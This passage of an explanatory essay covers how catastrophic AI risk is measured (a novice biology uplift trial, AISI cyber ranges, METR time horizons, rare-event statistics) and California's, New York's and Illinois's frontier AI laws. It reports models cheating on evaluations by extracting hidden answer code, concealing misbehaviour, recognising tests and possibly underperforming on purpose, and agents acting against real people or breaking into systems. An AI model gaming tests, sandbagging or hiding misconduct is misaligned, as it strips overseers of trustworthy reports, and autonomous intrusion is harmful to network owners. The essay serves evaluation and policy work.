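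Korea has not yet shown that a government can enforce both parts at once. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean civic groups object that the Act protects "users", meaning the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI, and offers little to the people those organisations assess. If a hiring system gave a woman in Seoul a low ranking, she would still have to rely mainly on Korea's older equal employment law.

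## Experiments that try to measure catastrophic capability

The EU and South Korea require developers of the largest models to assess the risk of large-scale harm, but largely leave them to work out how to measure it. Researchers cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe, so they test separate steps that would have to come before one.

### The chain from capability to harm

Suppose the attacker from the earlier hospital example wants to shut down all the hospital's computers. The model has to be capable of the technical work. It also has to give the attacker uplift, meaning that the attacker does better with the model than with tools already available, such as search engines. The attack then has to succeed against a real hospital, where staff may notice and stop it. Finally, the shutdown has to cause serious harm. Patients may die if the systems are down for a week, but the hospital may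 only have to postpone some appointments if it restores them within an hour.

| Link | Question | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the task in a test? | Exam questions, software tasks, simulated networks |
| Uplift | Do people do better with the model than without it? | Laboratory trial of novices |
| Success | Would the attack work against real defences? | Simulated networks, in part |
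| Harm | How much damage would follow? | None, since nobody could run one safely |

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = attempts per year × (success rate with AI − success rate without AI) × average damage per success

If there are 200 attempts a year, AI raises the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, and each success causes an average of $50 million in damage, then AI adds $100 million a year in expected damage. But if the number of attempts, the increase in the success rate and the damage per success could each be three times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from about $4 million to $2.7 billion. The formula also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, though it may lead more people to try.

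### A laboratory trial of novices

Exam questions are the cheapest way to test a model's knowledge of biology. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 per cent on biology questions and 48 per cent on chemistry questions. Models now do far better than these experts on the biology questions, but AISI warns that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher.

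*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. The study randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

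The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The risk ratio, one success rate divided by the other, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

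The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The trial clearly refutes those predictions about how many novices would succeed, but not the 2.25-fold uplift implied by the experts' and forecasters' figures, which lies inside the interval.

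If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 450 people in each group to detect such an effect nine times out of ten. Hong and colleagues recruited roughly a sixth as many, and each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory.

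After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect is positive. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. But it agrees with other signs of modest help. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of those without it. Both groups still rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like.

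So the trial makes it unlikely that models from mid-2025 tripled novices' success at tasks like these, and it rules out a tenfold effect. It can't rule out a doubling or no effect. It also covers only part of the uplift link. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they recruited novices rather than trained biologists, who might know better what to ask. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, and OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2.

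### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer that follows this rule assumes a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise, which reverses the usual burden of proof. In a hiring case, the applicant has to show a disparity that chance would seldom produce. By that standard, the trial's 5.2 and 6.6 per cent would be no evidence of an effect, and nobody would have to act. In a safety test, the developer would keep the safeguards because the same figures leave a doubling possible.

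The main argument for the reversal is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose safeguards cost a developer $10 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing a billion dollars. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of disaster without them is more than 2 per cent. If the tests can only place that chance between zero and 5 per cent, the developer can't tell whether the safeguards are worth their price. It can remove them next year if better tests show they are unnecessary, but it can't undo an epidemic that they might have prevented.

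The "cannot rule out" rule also gives a developer a reason to test carefully, because a weak test leaves the safeguards in place. If the developer had to add safeguards only after someone had shown that the model was dangerous, it would save money by running a weak test.

The phrase "could not rule out" conveys very little about probability. A developer can use it truthfully whether its experts put the chance of danger at 1 per cent or at 50. A legislator who reads it should therefore ask for the smallest effect the company's test could detect. Safeguard filters can also block legitimate questions from vaccine researchers.

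### Simulated attacks on company networks

Software researchers can repeat a test far more cheaply than biologists can. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over on its own. One range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

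AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. With only ten attempts each, luck could easily explain the difference. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

Neither range had anyone defending it, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity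 test in five hours*.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the attempts it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes, but a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in twenty. AISI can therefore be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this simulation is at least 78 per cent.

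It is unclear how far the result applies to real networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human team was watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no real users. Some other limits worked against the models, and AISI thinks a larger budget or a person steering the attack could improve the results.

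The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on cyber defence. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the test was not proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, because many of the security practices the NCSC commonly sees are worse than those in the simulation. This is an informed judgement, and nobody has measured what share of networks the models could compromise.

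AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy provides no direct evidence on uplift. But a person may need very little skill when the model works alone. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The attacker's main difficulty would be the safeguards on the public versions of these models. Haigh expects freely downloadable models with similar abilities during 2027, and users can often remove the safeguards from such models.

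Making such tests more realistic carries risks. AISI gave agents internet access in earlier tests because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened its controls. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access.

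### Time horizons and tests that run out of hard tasks

Each range gives a result for one network. To follow progress over many tasks, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the model's results, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. A simple version of the curve is:

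probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 99 per cent of tasks that take about ten minutes. The curve also predicts 1 per cent success at tasks of nearly 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks. Long tasks with low success rates matter most for catastrophic risk, because an attacker who can try a hundred times needs only one success. But METR's tasks are all far shorter than that, so the prediction is little more than a guess.

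METR's suite contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take an expert eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When METR added Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it also added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The strongest models had solved so many of the longest tasks that the suite could no longer show where they would fail.

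AISI had a similar problem with its own set of shorter cyber tasks, which it used in February to estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Only six of the tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, partly because success rates without the limit are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50 per cent horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

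| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research.

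Time horizons are imprecise even when models don't cheat. METR (2026) could not rule out that correcting for uncertainty in how long experts take would cut the strongest models' horizons by as much as 60 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those that take experts between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter when the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

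Companies' records of real work also suggest lower figures than the test suites do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He is probably right about ordinary research, where instructions are vague and success is hard to define. The argument is weaker for network attacks, because an attacker has a clear goal and can usually tell when they have reached it.

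METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The new tasks have not solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

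### What a clean record can show about rare events

The events that frontier laws are meant to prevent are rare, and a developer will usually hope to report that its tests found none. Suppose a model gets 1,000 dangerous requests and refuses every one. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. To find the highest rate that reasonably fits the result, a statistician asks how large the failure probability p could be before a perfect record in n independent trials became very unlikely, usually less than 5 per cent:

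(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, the rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.3 per cent. A model that then received a million such requests could comply with about 3,000 of them and still be consistent with the test result. The developer would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

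At $168 a run, 3,000 attempts at a range like Zero Energy would cost about $500,000 and, if they all failed, could lower the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1 per cent. Three million attempts would cost about $500 million. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues can't produce a record of only failures at any cost, because some people succeed without AI.

Small tests are much less informative. If a model fails all ten attempts, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 26 per cent. A model that failed all ten attempts in AISI's first range might therefore have been almost as capable as Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten.

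The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same task often aren't. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A developer might reach 1,000 trials by running 100 different requests ten times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the request, the runs count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

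Data on a few hundred applicants can reveal a large gap in hiring, but a laboratory needs far more data to show that something almost never happens. A laboratory with a better record also has fewer failures to learn from.

### The evaluation gap

The rule of three gives a bound that applies only under the conditions of the test. Running more trials of the same kind does not narrow the evaluation gap, which is the difference between how a model scores in tests before release and how it behaves in real use.

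Some of the gap comes from differences in equipment, time and skill. When AISI limited the amount of text that GPT-5.5 could process, the model fell short on one of the six longest cyber tasks. Without the limit, it solved that task on every attempt. A user with a larger budget than the tester could therefore get more out of the same model. In biology, tests may instead overstate how much models help, since models that beat experts in exams gave novices only modest help in a laboratory.

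A more troublesome cause is that some models can distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. During a test, a model might deliberately do badly at a task it would complete in real use, or it might follow its rules only when the task looks like a test.

Suppose a model breaks its rules in 2 per cent of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will see a failure rate of only 0.2 per cent. If they see no failures at all, the recognised tests contain no information about real use, and only the others count. Where r is the share of tests that the model recognises, the upper bound becomes:

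p ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − r)]

If the model recognises 90 per cent of tests (r = 90 per cent), only 100 of 1,000 clean trials count, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, only ten count, and the bound is back at about 26 per cent. The tester doesn't know r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Recognising that a test is a simulation weakens a positive result much less than a negative one. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have recognised Zero Energy as a simulation, but it still had to find a way through the network. Unless the model cheated, its success shows that it has the ability under those conditions. A model that fails may have the ability but not have used it.

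METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, cheating, and concealing misbehaviour. METR found the visibility of this behaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI would probably have noticed something worse too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Auditors of hiring software don't have this problem when they use past records, because the software made its decisions before the audit.

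### What "reliably measured" would require

A legislature that wants to wait until catastrophic risk can be reliably measured needs some idea of what would count as a reliable measurement. The test would have to measure a step on the path to catastrophe, with enough independent trials that the remaining uncertainty would not change the legislature's decision. Its conditions would have to resemble real use, including safeguards and defenders, and the model must not behave differently because it detects the test. Someone other than the developer should be able to check the result, and it has to arrive before newer models make it out of date.

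Some positive findings on the capability link come close to this standard. AISI, which doesn't depend on OpenAI for its conclusions, has shown that two models can take over a particular simulated network. All 23 completed attempts succeeded, which luck can't explain. Measuring a success rate is also affordable. In the earlier example, the laboratory's limit less its safety margin was 40 per cent of attempts. It couldn't safely rely on six successes in 20 attempts, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 54 per cent. With about 80 attempts and the same success rate, the upper end would be close to 40 per cent. Those attempts would cost about $13,000 if each cost as much as a Zero Energy run.

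Findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability don't meet the standard, because a larger budget, a better setup or full effort from the model could reverse them. Outsiders often can't check them either. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its general conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

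The evidence on uplift falls short mainly because it is small in scale and old. A randomised trial is the right method, and repeating the one by Hong and colleagues with current models and about 900 people would meet most of the standard. But their trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared the following February, by which time several newer models were available. A larger trial would probably take longer. The same method would be quicker for cyberattacks, because participants wouldn't have to wait for cells to grow.

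Nobody has reliably measured how often attacks with frontier models succeed against real defences. A test range defended by a human security team would help, and AISI plans tests with active defences. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 prove that attacks on real systems can succeed, but nobody can calculate a success rate without also counting the failed attempts. No test of a model can measure how many patients would die after an attack on a hospital, because that depends on the hospital's backups and on how quickly its doctors can return to paper records.

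## California's frontier laws, from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature has passed two bills on frontier models without waiting for reliable measurements of the danger. SB 1047, passed in August 2024, would have made developers responsible for preventing catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, mostly requires developers to publish how they manage the risk and to follow what they publish. California has unusual influence over the industry because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

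### The duties in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that adapted a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the adaptation used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A vendor that adapted such a model to rank CVs would have stayed far below both thresholds.

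The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The same thresholds applied to harm from a model that acted with little supervision in ways that would be a serious crime for a person. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

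Before training began, the developer had to have protections in place against theft and misuse of the model, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as hospitals that depended on the model.

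Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Companies that operate very large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

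The ban on release would have been hard to apply. Suppose a laboratory's model takes over an undefended simulated hospital network in 30 per cent of attempts. The laboratory can't tell from that result how many real attacks would succeed or how much damage they would cause, so it can't tell whether the risk of a $500 million disaster is unreasonable. To judge whether the laboratory had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how thoroughly it investigated the risk and how its protocol compared with those of developers with similar models. The laboratory could have used that comparison to find out whether it was behind its competitors, but not whether all of them were too lax.

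The attorney general would have been the main enforcer, though an employee punished for reporting a danger could also have asked a court for an order. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing would have faced a maximum penalty of $100 million the first time and $300 million after that. The attorney general could also have sought damages or a court order, so the state could have acted before anyone was hurt.

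### Newsom's veto and the sponsors' answers

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Considering context makes sense for hiring, where the danger lies in what an employer does with the software, but much less sense for the hospital attack. The attacker can rent the same general model that a dentist uses for invoices, so the dentist's harmless use is no reason to leave the model untested.

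His objection about size was stronger. He warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train from scratch would have escaped the law. This is an argument for a wider bill, though, which fits poorly with Newsom's worry that SB 1047 would hold back innovation.

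Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about how their capabilities are developing. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". His office said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that leading AI researchers had helped write it. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. Their support shows that serious scientists shared the concern, but not how fast dangerous capabilities were growing, which was what Newsom had asked about.

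Wiener argued more persuasively that safety promises were voluntary and that the veto left the laboratories with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Wiener also complained that Newsom's office had not raised its criticisms while legislators could still amend the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google supported the veto and thanked the governor.

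### The expert report and "trust but verify"

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise the state. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The group argued neither for nor against any particular bill, but thought policymakers should consider evidence from modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as harms that had already happened. Because the science of evaluating AI was immature, the group also recommended rules that would generate better evidence for later laws.

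The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers know most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and how they manage the risks, and others should be able to check those disclosures. To support this checking, the report recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the group's comparison with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The comparison is limited because tobacco companies had a finding to hide, whereas a laboratory may not know whether its model could shut down a hospital. In that case, disclosure still lets outsiders judge how hard the laboratory looked, but it doesn't tell them whether the model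 has that ability.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main bills after SB 1047, in California, New York and Michigan, focused more on transparency and less on liability.

### Catastrophic risk and covered companies in SB 53

To count as catastrophic under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a harm must not only exceed the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

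- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal asks a model to find weak points in hospital networks and write the code, then directs the attack himself, the attack seems to fall outside this definition, however many patients die, because a human is supervising. If the model conducts the attack alone, as two OpenAI models did in AISI's simulation, the definition covers it. SB 1047 would have covered both cases. Ten separate attacks that each cause $200 million in damage would not count under SB 53 either, unless a court treated them as a single incident.

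The Act also excludes risks from information available in a similar form from other sources. This follows the working group's advice to focus on marginal risk.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the Act's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A startup that raised $2 billion, spent half of it on training and had annual revenue of $400 million would not need a safety framework.

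Business groups that wanted the bill amended made a similar objection. In their letter to the committee, they argued that small companies can build risky models, gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and quoted the working group's caution against thresholds based on developer size. The legislature had nevertheless raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, which would have covered the laboratory in the example, to $500 million.

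Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the Act provides fines only for large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored these duties.

### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework describes how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Act sets no particular standard for any of these elements.

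SB 53 mainly constrains a company by requiring it to follow its own rules. In an earlier example, a laboratory set its limit at success in 50 per cent of attempts on a simulated hospital network, less a safety margin of ten percentage points, which makes the effective limit 40 per cent. If it published those figures and then released a model that succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts, without the safeguards it had promised, it would violate SB 53. A competitor that had promised only to take appropriate measures could probably release the same model legally. A precise framework is therefore more useful to the public but riskier for the company that writes it.

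A company may also weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need an official to approve the justification. In the EU, by contrast, companies that follow the Code of Practice have to justify their limits to the AI Office.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, if any did. Companies may use the model documentation they already publish, usually called a system card. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

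The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. An accurate summary can still reveal little. If a laboratory reports that its model failed every attempt at a simulated attack, readers need to know whether the model made ten attempts or 3,000, but the Act does not expressly require the laboratory to give the number.

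### Internal use, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers can use a model for their own work long before they sell it, so a dangerous ability may appear before any transparency report is due. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators made the summaries confidential. Business groups still feared that criminals or foreign governments could steal them from the state. The same office receives reports of serious incidents, a duty that the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 have since tested.

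Because officials mostly see summaries, they depend on employees to tell them when a summary is wrong. Suppose a member of a company's safety team learns that the company ran 20 attempts at a simulated attack when its framework promised 80. She may report the violation to the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. If it fires her and she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

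These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. Other employees can report violations under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 leaves out the contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical harms whom SB 1047 would have protected, so an outside specialist hired to attack a laboratory's model has no protection under the Act. This omission is serious because outside testers are among the few people who can compare a company's published summary with what happened in the test.

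The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. Business groups still called the penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. California refused, but Colorado later adopted a 60-day period in its own law.

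### SB 1047's duties as disclosure duties

Side by side, the two bills show how California replaced requirements to prevent harm with requirements to describe prevention:

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | Take reasonable care against critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a summary of the risk assessment |
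| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Summary of the results |
| Security | Reasonable protection against theft and misuse | Description of how the company protects unreleased models |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to carry one out | Description of how the company responds to incidents |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Statement of how far outsiders took part |
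| Computing clusters | Operators must investigate certain customers | No duty |
| Changing the thresholds | State agency could change the compute figures | State agency recommends changes to the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10 or 30 per cent of training cost, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic supported SB 53 largely because of this change. In its letter to the committee, the company said it preferred disclosure to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It also warned that without a law, laboratories could cut back their safety and disclosure programmes under competitive pressure.

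SB 53 largely requires what laboratories already do, but it makes it harder for them to stop. Before the law, a laboratory under pressure could have withdrawn its framework and published nothing. Now it must at least have a framework and make any changes to its promises public.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York's governor then negotiated amendments, which KPMG says were designed to align the Act with many of California's provisions. The state also added an office to oversee the law.

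Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act closely mirrors the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies Illinois as the only American jurisdiction that requires AI laboratories to have an independent third party audit their safety practices.

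| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | Late 2025, amended in 2026 | July 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

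California nearly required audits too. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them yearly from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give a very young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

An audit against a company's own framework could catch a laboratory that ran 20 attempts after promising 80, but it would not necessarily assess whether a 50 per cent limit set by that framework is appropriate. An audit's value also depends heavily on the auditor. New York City requires independent audits of hiring software, but the State Comptroller's staff still found potential violations among companies that had published one. Those auditors had a formula to apply, while an auditor of frontier models will have to decide whether a laboratory tried hard enough to make its model succeed at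 a simulated attack, which takes far more judgement.

OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that a template built around the largest models suits the largest developers but still affects startups that build on those models. The effect is probably indirect, because a startup that only rents a frontier model has no duties under SB 53, though its supplier could pass on the cost of compliance.

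Congress has not adopted the template. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among states on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### The first year and the problem of verification

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that dangers still hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, as models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They regard the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because it makes companies produce information that lawmakers can use later.

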